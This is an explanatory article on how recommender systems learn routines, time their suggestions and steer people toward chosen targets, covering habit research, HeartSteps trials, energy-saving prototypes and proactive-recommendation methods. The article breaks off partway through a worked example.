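# Recommender systems that shape habits: how they work, what they change and when steering is acceptable

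## What is the difference between matching a preference and shaping a habit?

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items or actions for a particular person. Recommenders pick the next song on a music service, order the posts in a social media feed and fill the front page of an online shop. A fitness app may use one to suggest a walk. Companies usually describe this work as matching people with things that suit their tastes. What people see every day can also change what they routinely do, and some designers build recommenders for that purpose. Telling matching from shaping requires clear distinctions between a habit, a preference and a record of clicks, which are easy to confuse. Often the recommender has only the record of clicks.

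### How a recommender works

A recommender system starts with a history of what a person watched, bought, skipped or rated, and when. The software uses this history to predict how the person would respond to each available item, then ranks the items by predicted response and shows the top few. The person clicks, watches to the end or scrolls past, and that response is added to the history. The company then retrains the software on the longer history (some systems update after every response), and the cycle repeats. The system's policy is the rule that turns a history into the next recommendation.

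*Looking Back to the Future* (MacKenzie, 2026) sorts adaptive systems by how much past behaviour they use, with newsfeeds and film or shopping recommenders using roughly months of it. Software that adjusts an eye-tracking cursor uses a second or less.

Two common methods show what the prediction step involves. Matrix factorisation starts from a huge table with a row for each person and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, since nobody has rated or watched more than a sliver of the catalogue, and the algorithm estimates the missing values from the ones it has. A contextual linear bandit learns as it goes. It models the response to a recommendation as

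response = θ · x + noise,

where x is a list of numbers describing the person and the item, and θ is a list of weights standing for preferences. After each response the algorithm revises its estimate of θ. Mostly it shows the item with the best predicted response, and now and then it shows a less certain one in order to learn more. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, point out that both methods, in their standard form, treat preferences as fixed. The rating table does not change with time, and neither does θ.

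The company decides what counts as a good response. Commercial recommenders are mostly designed to increase engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, purchases or time spent. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), companies have widely dropped systems that rely on people's own ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well.

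### What makes an action a habit

A habit is a learned link between a recurring situation and an action, which lets the situation trigger the action with little deliberation. The trigger, or cue, can be a time, a place, an event, a feeling or the preceding action. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) explain in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* that when someone repeats a rewarding action in a stable setting, memory gradually ties the action to features of that setting. After enough repetitions, the setting alone brings the action to mind, and people tend to do what comes to mind unless they have the motivation and the opportunity to stop themselves. The paper opens with the example of a professor who walks to the door he has used for years although he knows that builders have closed it.

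The journalist Charles Duhigg made a simpler version famous as the "habit loop". In an interview on the American radio programme *Morning Edition* (Michigan Public, 2012), he divided it into a cue that triggers the behaviour, a routine, which is the behaviour itself, and a reward, which determines whether the brain stores the sequence. The scheme is a reasonable first approximation, but it may suggest that someone has to supply a reward. *Creatures of habit*, an article that applies general habit research to clinicians' behaviour, reports that an action people already enjoy needs no added reward, and that adding one can weaken their own motivation and so slow the formation of the habit.

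Some psychologists hold that all action, including habit, serves a goal, so the professor must have kept the goal of using the old door. Wood and colleagues reply that nobody can test this view, since a defender can always propose another hidden goal after an experiment rules out the last. They also cite animal studies in which rats trained for a long time to press a lever for food kept pressing after they no longer valued the food. The dispute matters for recommenders because if every action served a goal, every click would be evidence of something the person was after, which is close to the assumption behind training a system on engagement.

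The best everyday evidence against that assumption is a cinema experiment. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave 98 people either hour-old or week-old popcorn while they watched film trailers. People disliked the stale popcorn whatever their habits. Those who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema ate less of it when it was stale, by about 30 percentage points of the box, but those who usually ate it there finished about 63% of the box either way. When another 60 people watched music videos in a campus meeting room, even the habitual eaters ate less of the stale popcorn than the fresh. In a second experiment, held entirely in the cinema, habitual eaters also ate less of the stale popcorn when they had to use their non-dominant hand.

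So a habit can persist against a preference, at least where the cue is present. The result is somewhat less clear than the usual retelling suggests. Habitual eaters in the cinema ate about ten percentage points less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. They also measured habit by asking how often people ate popcorn at the cinema, and frequency is a poor measure of habit. The change of room still supports the interpretation, because frequency alone does not explain why regular popcorn eaters avoided stale popcorn more in a different room.

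In everyday speech, a habit is often just something people do a lot, as *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* observes, but researchers define it more strictly. The guidelines in *How does habit form?* (2022) rule out inferring a habit from frequency alone and treat habit strength as a matter of degree. For example, a smoker might light a cigarette on waking without thinking, then smoke another later after considering a friend's invitation. A count of cigarettes treats both the same, though only the first is a habit. Similarly, a viewer may open an app every evening because a new episode comes out, rather than out of habit.

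Habit also doesn't usually mean acting against one's intentions. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) prompted 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week to report what they were doing. Habit triggered 65% of the reported behaviours, and 76% matched the person's intentions, so at least 41% were both habitual and intended. Habit and preference therefore lead to the same behaviour for much of the day, though conflicts like the popcorn example are useful for telling them apart.

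Addiction is narrower than habit. Its typical signs are difficulty controlling use, craving, withdrawal, and continued use despite harm. Someone who opens Instagram whenever they are stuck in a queue, but hardly misses it when they leave their phone at home, has a habit. In Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood's survey of 380 American Instagram users, summarised in Nature Asia's *Psychology* (2025), 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, while 2% had symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction. Ahene reports in *Most Instagram Users Overestimate Their Addiction to Social Media, Study Finds* that people who used Instagram more had stronger habits, but that hours of use did not by themselves determine the risk of addiction.

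### How long a habit takes to form

The standard figure comes from Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*. They asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose a healthy action they did not yet do and to tie it to a daily event, for instance eating fruit with lunch or running before dinner. For 84 days the volunteers reported whether they had done it and rated how automatic it felt, on a scale from 0 to 42. To each person's ratings the researchers fitted the curve

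y = a − b·e^(−cx),

where y is automaticity on day x, a is the plateau, b is the distance from the starting level up to the plateau, and c is the speed of the climb. They counted a habit as formed when the curve reached 95% of its plateau, which happens at x = −ln(a/20b)/c. The median values were a = 35, b = 30 and c = 0.042, and putting them into the formula gives about 68 days. On that curve the first day adds about 1.2 points of automaticity and the sixtieth about 0.1, so early repetitions do most of the work.

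The median time to form a habit was 66 days, with a range of 18 to 254. These figures cover only the 39 people whose ratings fitted the curve well, out of 82 who supplied enough data. About half of the volunteers did not repeat the action consistently enough to form a habit. Recording stopped on day 84, so any longer time is extrapolated. Exercise took a median of 91 days, compared with 65 for eating and 59 for drinking, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. Missing a single day lowered automaticity by only 0.29 points, and it recovered once the person resumed.

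*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), a later meta-analysis, covers 20 experiments on health habits with 2,601 participants, but only four of them reported how long a habit took to form, and those four differed too much to pool. Two gave medians, of 59 and 66 days, and the 66-day figure is the one from Lally and colleagues. In the study with the 59-day median, individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days, and only 23% of participants reached the threshold for a habit. A study of daily stretching gave means of 106 days for people who stretched in the morning and 154 for those who stretched in the evening. Singh and colleagues rated 11 of the 20 experiments as having a high risk of bias. Their overall estimate of two to five months is a reasonable rough guide, and the popular figure of 21 days fits only the quickest participants.

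All four studies followed people trying to take up a healthy behaviour. None measured how long a viewing or scrolling habit takes to form. Such a habit might form faster, because viewing and scrolling are easy and pleasant and people can do them many times a day. But if the pace is even roughly similar, a company that tests a new ranking rule for two or three weeks will see behaviour change well before it can know whether a habit has formed.

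### Revealed, stated and meta-preferences

A preference is what a person wants or values, as distinct from what they do. Researchers identify preferences in several ways, and the results can differ for the same person. Suppose a woman watches crime series most nights, tells a survey that she likes documentaries best, and wishes she cared less about television. Her viewing indicates her revealed preference, which economists infer from choices. Her survey answer is her stated preference. Her wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences or habits to have. Franklin and colleagues add preferences about how one's preferences change. The same woman might be glad if a friend's enthusiasm won her over to opera, but object if an app did it without her noticing.

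Stated preferences have well-known faults, since people misreport and the wording of a question can sway them. Revealed preferences have a deeper one. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann: nobody can work out from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how rationally the person pursues it, unless they bring in assumptions about what is good for people. The same choices fit someone who wants a thing and picks well, and someone who does not want it and picks badly. An observer who saw only the boxes coming out of the cinema would have credited the habitual eaters with a taste for week-old popcorn. (Which kind of preference ought to have the last word is a separate dispute.)

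Franklin and colleagues use "preference" more widely, for any conscious or automatic process that produces liking or disliking, and they count habits among the automatic ones. The cinema experiments are a good reason to distinguish the terms, but habits and preferences influence each other. Behaviour often comes before a preference and helps create it, as when someone plays an album because it was on the front page and ends up loving it. A new taste caused by the recommender's choices is an induced preference shift.

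Matching takes a person's preferences as given and changes only what the system offers. Shaping a habit builds or strengthens the link between a cue and an action, and the person's preferences may or may not change too.

### Following a person, changing a person, and meaning to

Behaviour can change under a recommender in three quite different situations.

A recommender may be responding to a change in someone's habits that it didn't cause. For example, when a new parent starts watching short programmes, the system adjusts its recommendations to match. Some versions of matrix factorisation let predicted ratings change over time, and other recommenders estimate what a person wants in the current session.

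A recommender system can also change a person as a side effect. The algorithm models tastes as fixed, while its own recommendations change the tastes it is learning. Lankireddy and colleagues call such effects unintended consequences. Their examples range from a listener who discovers a favourite album to a social network that shows angry posts because people react to them.

Recommender systems steer people when their designers intend to change what those people do or want. The designers choose a target, which is an item or behaviour they want the person to arrive at, and build a policy that picks recommendations partly for their effect on the person's later behaviour or preferences. The purpose is that of the people who set the objective, so the software doesn't need one of its own. Some systems fall between intended change and side effect, because their designers name no target and only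 have the software maximise long-term reward by whatever means it finds.

Suppose a streaming service's log records a subscriber's last click of the evening at about 22:30 one week, 22:50 the next, then 23:10, then 23:30. Perhaps her shifts at work have moved, and the recommender has been offering more at the hours when she now watches. Perhaps the recommender, trained to predict clicks, suggested cliffhangers because she usually clicks on the next episode after one. In that case, each extra episode would have kept her watching later, the later clicks would have gone into her history, and the next round of training would have produced more late-night suggestions. Or perhaps the company wanted her to watch later into the evening and designed the recommender to get her there twenty minutes at a time.

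The log can be identical in all three cases because it records only the time, the items on the screen and the item she clicked. It doesn't record what she would have watched if the screen had offered something else, which we would need to know to tell whether the recommender followed her behaviour or changed it. Her behaviour also doesn't show whether a change was deliberate, so evidence of that has to come from the company's objectives and design documents. Four weeks of watching later in the evening don't establish a habit either. A persistence test checks whether changed behaviour continues after the recommendations that produced it have stopped. But she would also keep watching late if her work shifts had moved, so the test needs a comparison with similar people who never received those recommendations.

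## How does a system learn a person's routines and choose the moment to speak?

Software meant to change a routine must first detect it, then send a suggestion while the person can still act differently. Researchers on household energy have worked mainly on detection, using records of when people switch appliances on and off. Researchers on physical activity have worked more on timing and have run better experiments.

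### From power readings to a routine

Electricity use is a convenient record of routines, since most people cook, wash and heat water at similar times each day. *I Want to ... Change* (Sardianos, Varlamis and colleagues, 2019) presents a recommender designed around such records. Its main example is John, who switches on his water heater for a bath when he gets home from work at about six. His arrival time varies with traffic, so over a year the pattern looks like "weekdays, some time between four and seven". The heater runs for 15 minutes in hot weather and 30 in cold, except when John forgets to switch it off.

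Smart plugs, which sit between an appliance and the wall socket, measure the appliance's power use every minute. Other sensors record temperature, humidity and whether anyone is in the room. The software treats a sudden rise in power as someone switching the appliance on, and a sudden fall as someone switching it off. It then records the circumstances of each event in coarse categories, because hardly any two evenings would match on exact times and temperatures. For example, 17:52 becomes a two-hour slot and 4°C becomes "low".

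The next step is association rule mining, a technique best known for finding products that retail customers tend to buy together. Here it finds circumstances and actions that tend to occur together and expresses them as rules of the form "circumstances ⇒ action". Two numbers describe each rule. Support is the share of all records that contain both the circumstances and the action. Confidence is the share of records with those circumstances that also contain the action. An invented log of ten evenings illustrates both calculations.

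| Evening | Weather | Did John switch the heater on? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | cold | yes |
| Tuesday | cold | yes |
| Wednesday | mild | no |
| Thursday | cold | yes |
| Friday | cold | no |
| Saturday | cold | no |
| Sunday | mild | no |
| Monday | cold | yes |
| Tuesday | mild | yes |
| Wednesday | cold | yes |

Take the rule "cold weekday ⇒ heater on". It holds on five of the ten evenings, so

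support = 5/10 = 0.50.

Six of the evenings were cold weekdays, and John used the heater on five of them, so

confidence = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

Over all ten evenings he used the heater 60% of the time, so he is more likely than usual to use it on a cold weekday. Sardianos and colleagues found their rules with the Apriori algorithm, which avoids trying every possible combination. It counts single circumstances and drops the rare ones, then builds pairs from those that remain, then larger sets. This misses no frequent combination, because a combination can't occur more often than its rarest part.

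When live readings match a rule, the system sends John's phone a suggestion for a small change. In the conference slides by Sardianos and colleagues, John comes home on a cold afternoon and turns the heater on, and the system suggests turning it off after 28 minutes instead of 30. The researchers took the approach from Duhigg's habit loop. The cue stays the same, the routine changes slightly, and the app displays the saving as a reward.

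### What the 36% figure measures

The researchers had not yet installed the system in anyone's home, so they tested its pattern-finding on a public dataset of minute-by-minute readings from one house near Paris, covering 47 months. Because the dataset had no weather records, the rules they found used only the appliance, the time slot and whether it was a weekday.

Nearly all of these rules had a confidence between 0.49 and 0.51 because of the log's format. The log has a row for every event, and every "on" is followed by an "off", but it has no row for an evening when nothing happened. John's five cold weekdays with the heater would therefore produce five "on" rows and five "off" rows, and a confidence of 0.5 whatever his habits were. Only support is still informative, and it identifies only the busy times of day. To estimate how likely John is to use the heater on a cold weekday, the software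 also needs records of the evenings when he didn't use it.

The events are uncertain too. The dataset gave only the kitchen's total consumption, so the researchers grouped the jumps in power by size and assigned each group to appliances by typical wattage (2,400 watts for an oven, 1,200 for a microwave). They could not check the assignments, and some of the resulting counts look odd. The dishwasher appears to start about 50 times a month, and the figures for the oven and the microwave differ by less than one use a month in every two-hour slot. Ovens and dishwashers turn their heating elements on and off during a single use, so some of the 29,255 kitchen "actions" may be thermostat cycles rather than separate uses.

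Sardianos and colleagues searched the first 80% of the period for patterns and found 17 recurring moments, all between 7 pm and 1 am. These matched 36.3% of the 5,851 kitchen actions in the remaining nine and a half months, which is the basis for the paper's claim that recurring moments cover more than 35% of future activities. This test of prediction is lenient because the score doesn't drop when the system would have sent a suggestion on an evening when nobody used the oven. Nobody received a suggestion, so the test can't support the claim in the paper's title that such recommendations "can change users' energy habits".

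The group developed the design further in REHAB-C (Recommendations for Energy Habits Change) and several related prototypes. One, described in *The emergence of Explainability of Intelligent Systems* (2020), adds a reason to each suggestion and a "persuasive fact" about how much the person would save. Another, described in *Intelligent edge-based recommender system for internet of energy applications* (2021), combines live readings of room occupancy and appliance use with the person's known habits, and records whether the person accepts, rejects or ignores each suggestion. This record improves on the 2019 design by giving the software some evidence about which moments suit the person.

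Sardianos, Varlamis and colleagues (2020), in *Reshaping consumption habits by exploiting energy-related micro-moment recommendations*, tried the idea in one office at a university in Athens. If a sensor detected nobody for 15 minutes, or if there was enough daylight, the system sent a message suggesting that the occupant turn off the lights. Accepting the message was enough, since the software then operated the switch. The lights were on for an average of 2.98 and 2.04 hours a day in the two weeks with the system, compared with 3.78 hours in the week before and 5.03 in the week after. With one office and four weeks, differences in daylight or in the occupant's timetable could explain part of the gap. Even if the system caused all of it, lower consumption does not establish a new habit, because the occupant never had to remember the lights. (Whether improvements outlast the prompts is a question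 for later trials.)

### Estimating how strong a habit is

Frequency finds a routine but is a poor measure of habit, as the cinema experiments suggested. Some researchers therefore try to compute habit strength directly. Their models keep a running score for each person, which rises when the person performs the action in its usual situation and falls when the person doesn't. In a simple version, with h between 0 and 1,

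after the action: h becomes h + a(1 − h)

after a miss: h becomes h − d·h,

where a and d set the speed of growth and decay. The first rule produces the same flattening curve that Lally and colleagues fitted to people's own ratings.

Zhang, Vanschoren and colleagues (2022) tested a more elaborate model of this kind in *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems*. In two studies, with 36 and 75 participants, they asked people to brush their teeth twice a day for three weeks and recorded the brushing with motion sensors. Predictions from computed habit strength were right 68.6% of the time in the first study and 76.1% in the second. They were more accurate than predictions from people's reported motives and attitudes, but no more accurate than models that simply used past brushing.

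The result is not very surprising, because the software computes the habit score from past brushing, so the score can't contain information that the brushing record lacks. Three weeks is also a short time to form a habit. The score might still be useful for deciding when a person no longer needs reminders, but checking that would take a persistence test.

### Decision points and availability

A matching rule identifies a time when John usually acts, but he may not be free to read a message then, and the message may not make any difference. Unnecessary messages are also a problem, because people who receive too many start to ignore them or switch them off.

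Health researchers call a system that handles this problem a just-in-time adaptive intervention. In *Micro-Randomized Trials*, Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues describe it as a mobile application with explicit rules for when to offer which kind of support. A decision point is a moment when the system decides whether to send a suggestion. It may base this decision on the weather, the person's location, recent activity or anything else the phone can measure. In *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) call these inputs tailoring variables.

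Klasnja and colleagues' worked example is HeartSteps, an app and activity tracker that encourage inactive adults to walk. It has five decision points a day: the morning commute, lunchtime, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. Earlier data had shown that people regularly have a chance to move at these times. The suggestions fit the person's situation, so someone at work might get a suggestion to walk to the water cooler. When a suggestion would be pointless or dangerous, for instance because the person is already walking or is driving, the researchers count the person as unavailable and the system sends nothing. People can also snooze the suggestions for two to twelve hours.

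Decision points can depend on a person's behavior instead of the time of day. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022) describes a year-long version of the app in which the person's watch checks every five minutes whether they have taken fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. If so, the system may suggest getting up and moving around. This method can detect a long spell of sitting at any hour, but only if the person is wearing the watch and it sends its data quickly.

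Psychological theory gives designers little help with such choices. A theory may recommend making plans or setting goals, but as Klasnja and colleagues point out, it rarely specifies how soon to lower a goal after someone misses it, or on which evenings planning is worthwhile. An ordinary randomised trial doesn't settle these questions either, because it compares people who have the whole app with people who don't, and so doesn't show which message helped or when.

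### How a micro-randomised trial works

A micro-randomised trial randomises each person again at every decision point. The HeartSteps design that Klasnja and colleagues published had five decision points a day for 42 days, so each person was randomised 210 times. Each time, the software had a 40% chance of sending a suggestion, or about two a day, and it picked at random between a suggestion to walk and one to break up a period of sitting.

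The researchers then look at what happens shortly after each decision point. For every point t, the effect they want is

effect(t) = average steps after a suggestion − average steps after no suggestion,

counting only people who were available at the time. Chance alone determines who gets a suggestion, so on average the two groups of moments don't differ in weather, mood or workload. To see whether the effect changes, researchers can fit a model such as

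outcome = baseline + A(b₀ + b₁ × day),

where A is 1 if the software sent a suggestion and 0 if it didn't. Here b₀ is the effect at the start, and a negative b₁ means that the effect shrinks as the days pass. The baseline can include other influences on walking, as long as the suggestion itself couldn't have affected them.

The design needs few participants because each person serves as their own comparison many times. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 participants would be enough to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, even if people were available only half of the time. However, the trial measures effects over minutes or hours. It can show that a suggestion at lunchtime led to a walk and, with some extra analysis, that it led to one the following day, but it was not designed to show whether the person became more active in the long term.

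### The HeartSteps result

The six-week HeartSteps trial involved 44 adults. On average, sending a suggestion increased steps over the next 30 minutes by 14%, or about 35 steps on top of an average of 253. The evidence for this overall effect was borderline (p = 0.06). Suggestions to walk added 24%, or 59 steps, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

The effects declined steeply over the study, which the averages don't show. At the start, a suggestion of either kind increased steps in the next half-hour by 66%, or 167 steps, and a suggestion to walk increased them by 107%, or 271 steps. The researchers had listed a fading effect among their hypotheses in the trial's registration, which is reproduced in Veeva's *A Micro-Randomized Trial of HeartSteps, an mHealth Intervention for Increasing Physical Activity*.

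The usual explanation for the shrinking effect is that people get used to messages or tired of them, but the design allows others. People who snooze the app are left out of the comparison until the snooze ends, so the estimates for the first and last weeks may describe different mixes of people. The effect could also shrink because the app did what its designers hoped. If the suggestions had built a habit of walking after lunch, people would walk then with or without a message, and the measured effect of a message would shrink towards zero.

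*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019), an analysis of the same trial, found that after a period with many suggestions, the next suggestion tended to have a smaller effect and later step counts tended to be lower. A growing habit should have raised later step counts, so fatigue fits the pattern better. The drop in steps could also have other causes, such as a busy week following an active one.

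### Newer trials and the search for the right moment

If timing matters to a just-in-time system, its messages should work better at some moments than at others. The largest recent test involved people in cardiac rehabilitation, the supervised exercise programme that follows a heart attack or heart surgery. Atluri (2026), in *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity*, analysed 70,552 randomisations among 108 participants over six months. Each participant chose four times of day and had a 25% chance at each of getting a text on their smartwatch and phone. The texts were tailored to the time, the weather and the stage of rehabilitation, and about half used the participant's preferred name.

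In the first 30 days, a text raised the number of steps in the following hour by 17% among Fitbit users (95% confidence interval 7% to 28%) and by 10% among Apple Watch users (−1% to 20%). The Apple Watch interval includes zero, so that result is compatible with no effect. The texts were most effective in this first phase, and both the size of the effect and its early peak resembled the HeartSteps result.

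The time of day when a text arrived (morning, lunchtime, afternoon or evening) made no consistent difference, and neither did whether it arrived on a weekday or at the weekend. Adding the person's name didn't help. Fitbit users seemed to respond more at lunchtime than in the afternoon during the first month, but the difference was borderline, and it was much smaller among Apple Watch users. The paper's two main tables contain 64 comparisons between kinds of text and kinds of participant. About three would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, and five passed. All five concerned age, sex or the type of heart procedure, and none held up across both devices and both periods.

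Timing may still matter, because participants had already picked times that suited them, so the trial compared four reasonable moments and never tested a bad one. Every text was tailored to the circumstances to some degree, so the analysis can't measure how much tailoring as a whole contributed. The researchers also did not know whether people read a text when it arrived. The trial does undermine the assumption that a designer can improve results much by choosing a fixed best hour for everyone. Atluri suggests that algorithms that learn from each person's responses may do better.

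### Learning when to stay silent

The simplest learning algorithms for this job are bandit methods, which recommenders also use to choose items. They learn by trying options. For notifications, the options may be different messages, or just sending a message or sending nothing.

Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* describes how the language-learning company picks its practice reminders. The company began with the results of about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. The engineers compared each message only with other messages sent to the same type of learner. Some messages only go to learners with a long run of daily practice, and many of them would have done a lesson anyway, so simply counting how many people did a lesson after each message would have been misleading.

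They also found that a new message works better than one the learner has seen before. This is awkward for a standard bandit algorithm, which settles on the best option and repeats it. Duolingo's algorithm therefore lowers the score of any message that the learner has seen recently, and lets the score recover along the kind of curve that the company uses to model how people forget words. A simple rule of that type is

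current score = usual score − penalty × 0.5^(d/h),

where d is the number of days since the learner last saw the message and h is the number of days in which the penalty halves. Suppose a message usually brings 3 more learners in every hundred back to practise, the penalty is 2 and h is 10 days. The day after use its score is about 1.1, and a month after use it is back to about 2.75. In the meantime a weaker but fresher message may come first.

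The company says that within weeks of the change, more learners were completing lessons more often and tens of thousands of new learners returned, but it gives no percentage. The algorithm decides only which reminder to send. This addresses boredom with repeated wording, but the number of reminders stays the same, so it doesn't help someone who finds all of them annoying.

*Dynamic Planning and Learning under Recovering Rewards* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2021) studies a general version of the problem, in which an option's expected reward drops as soon as the system uses it and recovers while the option goes unused. The system therefore has to weigh the reward from using an option now against the smaller reward it will bring if used again soon. At Twitter, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the decision whether to send a push notification at all (*Is now a good time?*),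 since too many may lead a user to disable them. Their system used reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn which actions bring the most reward over time. In an experiment on the live service, more users kept coming back.

### A worked example: the HeartSteps penalty

HeartSteps V2, the second version of the app, shows in detail how an algorithm can weigh a suggestion's benefit now against its cost later. Liao and colleagues gave each participant a "dosage" score, written X, that records how many suggestions they have had lately. At each decision point the software multiplies the old score by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent anything since the last one:

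X(next) = 0.95 × X(now) + 1 if it sent a suggestion

X(next) = 0.95 × X(now) if it didn't.

Someone who starts at zero and gets five suggestions in a row has a score of about 4.5. After two days (ten decision points) without a suggestion, the score falls to about 2.7. Each suggestion loses half its weight in two to three days.

Each night the software makes two estimates from the person's data. The first is how much a suggestion increases walking in the next 30 minutes, given the circumstances, along with how uncertain that estimate is. The second is how much future walking the person would lose because another suggestion raised the dosage. Call the immediate gain g and the later loss η (the Greek letter eta). The chance of sending is then

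P(send) = probability that g is greater than η,

except that the researchers never let it fall below 10% or rise above 80%.

Suppose the software estimates g at 0.20, on the logarithmic scale the researchers use for steps, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the person has had few suggestions and η is 0.05, the probability that g exceeds η is 93%, but the upper limit caps the chance of sending at 80%. If η rises to 0.25 after a week of frequent suggestions, the chance of sending drops to 31%, even though the estimated benefit hasn't changed.

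The limits keep some randomness in the system, so after the study the researchers can still compare moments with and without a suggestion, as in a micro-randomised trial. The software can also detect a change in a person's response, which it couldn't do if it had stopped sending suggestions. The drawback is that it keeps sending suggestions to people they don't help.

A longer horizon, meaning that the software counts consequences further into the future, is hard to use with little data. Five decision points a day over 90 days give at most 450 observations per person, and step counts are noisy. A full reinforcement learning method that had to estimate every delayed effect from these data would probably learn too slowly to be useful before the study ended. Reducing the whole history of suggestions to one dosage score is a compromise that captures fatigue but ignores every other way today's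 suggestion could affect next week. The researchers also gave the software starting estimates from the first HeartSteps trial, so that it didn't have to begin from nothing with each new participant.

In simulations based on 37 people from the first trial, the algorithm collected more total reward than a standard bandit for 29 of them. But the researchers programmed the simulated people to become less responsive as dosage rose, so the comparison shows that the penalty works if fatigue behaves as they assumed. It can't isolate the penalty's contribution, because the two algorithms also modelled ordinary walking differently.

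Early results from real participants were mixed. Seven of the first eight took more steps after the decision points than they had in their first week, before the suggestions began, and the eight gained an average of 125 steps per half-hour. There was no comparison group, so the gain could have come from the rest of the app or from the enthusiasm of people who had just joined a study. Two participants' results showed weaknesses in the algorithm. One person stopped responding, and the estimated benefit fell below zero, yet the software still had a 20% to 40% chance of sending a suggestion at each decision point. Another responded very well at first and got many suggestions. That person's response began to weaken around 10 July, but the chance of sending didn't start to fall until about 16 July. Liao and colleagues concluded that the penalty reacted too slowly and began to revise it.

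A quicker penalty would not settle what the software should save the person's patience for. In HeartSteps V2 the reward is the number of steps in the next half-hour, so the algorithm holds back only when silence should lead to more steps later. On Twitter the reward was related to users returning, and the algorithm held back when a notification might make that less likely. Neither calculation accounts for whether the person welcomes the interruption. Gazi and colleagues report that the HeartSteps team is changing the reward for the third version to target how people feel about physical activity, because recent evidence suggests that those feelings matter more than short bursts of walking in determining whether people stay active. The suggestions will also pair walking with something pleasant, in the hope that people will be more willing to receive them.

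## How can a system lead someone to new behaviour step by step?

A recommender can change its suggestions as the person changes, so that each one is close to what the person already does but slightly closer to a target. HeartSteps, by contrast, sends much the same suggestion from the first week to the last, which is to take a short walk now. In proactive recommendation, a company usually picks the target item in advance, and the software builds a guidance path to it from the person's current tastes. Health researchers use similar methods to help people reach their own goals, such as eating better or walking more.

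### The first guidance paths

When someone turns down a suggestion, an ordinary recommender tries something closer to the person's existing tastes. *Influential Recommender System* (Zhu, Ge and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes software that leads the person to an item that a company has chosen and the person may have no interest in. In one example, the paper's model, the Influential Recommender Network (IRN), produced a path to the comedy *Mille bolle blu* for a viewer whose history ended with the action film *Bulletproof*. The path began with six action films, moved on to the adventure comedy *Space Jam*, and continued through three lighter films to the target.

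To train IRN, a neural network, the researchers cut real viewing histories into stretches and treated the last item of each stretch as if it had been a target. The network learned to reproduce the items that led up to it. IRN also estimates how open each person is to unfamiliar items, and recommends a more direct path to the target for people who seem more open.

With targets picked at random, 25.9% of IRN's film paths reached the target within 20 steps, compared with 7.3% for the best conventional recommender the researchers adapted to the task. On music data, IRN's figure was 14.2%. These figures were calculated as if the person accepts every recommendation, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledged was a simplification. They suggested an experiment with people.

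A path planned on that assumption breaks down when somebody declines an item. Iterative preference guidance (IPG), the method of Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance*, therefore chooses one item at a time and ranks the catalogue again after each response. It builds on an ordinary recommender that describes every person and item with a list of numbers, so that similar tastes and items have similar lists. Each candidate gets the score

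score = p × g, where g = (c − u) · t.

Here p is the estimated chance that the person accepts the candidate, and u, c and t are the lists for the person, the candidate and the target. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. The guiding value g is positive if the candidate matches the target better than the person's current taste does.

Suppose the target is a comedy and the viewer likes thrillers. Each film's score is its chance of acceptance multiplied by its guiding value. Another thriller has a 60% chance of acceptance but a guiding value of −0.1, so it scores −0.06. A romantic comedy has a guiding value of 0.8 but only a 5% chance of acceptance, so it scores 0.04. An action comedy has a 40% chance and a guiding value of 0.3, so it scores 0.12 and ranks first. If she watches it, her list moves towards comedy, and a purer comedy may score highest next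 time. If she declines, the next suggestion has to be based on her existing taste.

Bi and colleagues tested IPG over 20 rounds on simulated people, who accepted 40% of its suggestions, compared with 56% for an ordinary recommender and 50% for IRN. Their interest in the target rose by 0.26 with IPG and 0.06 with IRN, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the researchers also wrote the rule for how the simulated people changed. After a person accepted an item, their new list was 80% their old list and 20% the item's, which is the same kind of change that IPG assumes when it calculates guiding values. The test shows that IPG can steer people whose tastes change this way, but not whether real people's tastes do.

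### How ProRL scores a path

ProRL, a system from 2026, uses reinforcement learning to search for better paths than those in past viewing histories. Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, score each path with three measures, which they took from earlier work:

increment of interest = log P(T | S + L) − log P(T | S)

increment of rank = rank(T | S) − rank(T | S + L)

average acceptance = [P(i₁ | S) + P(i₂ | S + i₁) + … + P(iₙ | S + i₁ + … + iₙ₋₁)] / n

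T is the target, S is the person's history, and L is the path of items i₁ to iₙ. A plus sign adds an item to the end of a history. P(x | y) is the estimated probability that a person with history y would accept item x, and rank(x | y) is the position of x in a ranking of the catalogue for that person, with 1 at the top. A user simulator, itself a recommender trained on past behaviour, supplies all of these estimates.

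The paper's illustration leads a science-fiction fan to a comedy by way of *WALL-E* (science fiction and animation) and *Zootopia* (animation and comedy). Suppose the target is *The Secret Life of Walter Mitty* and the simulator gives these invented probabilities:

| Film | Chance of acceptance at the start | Chance when the path reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| *WALL-E* | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| *Zootopia* | 0.40 | 0.60 |
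| *Walter Mitty* (target) | 0.02 | 0.10 |

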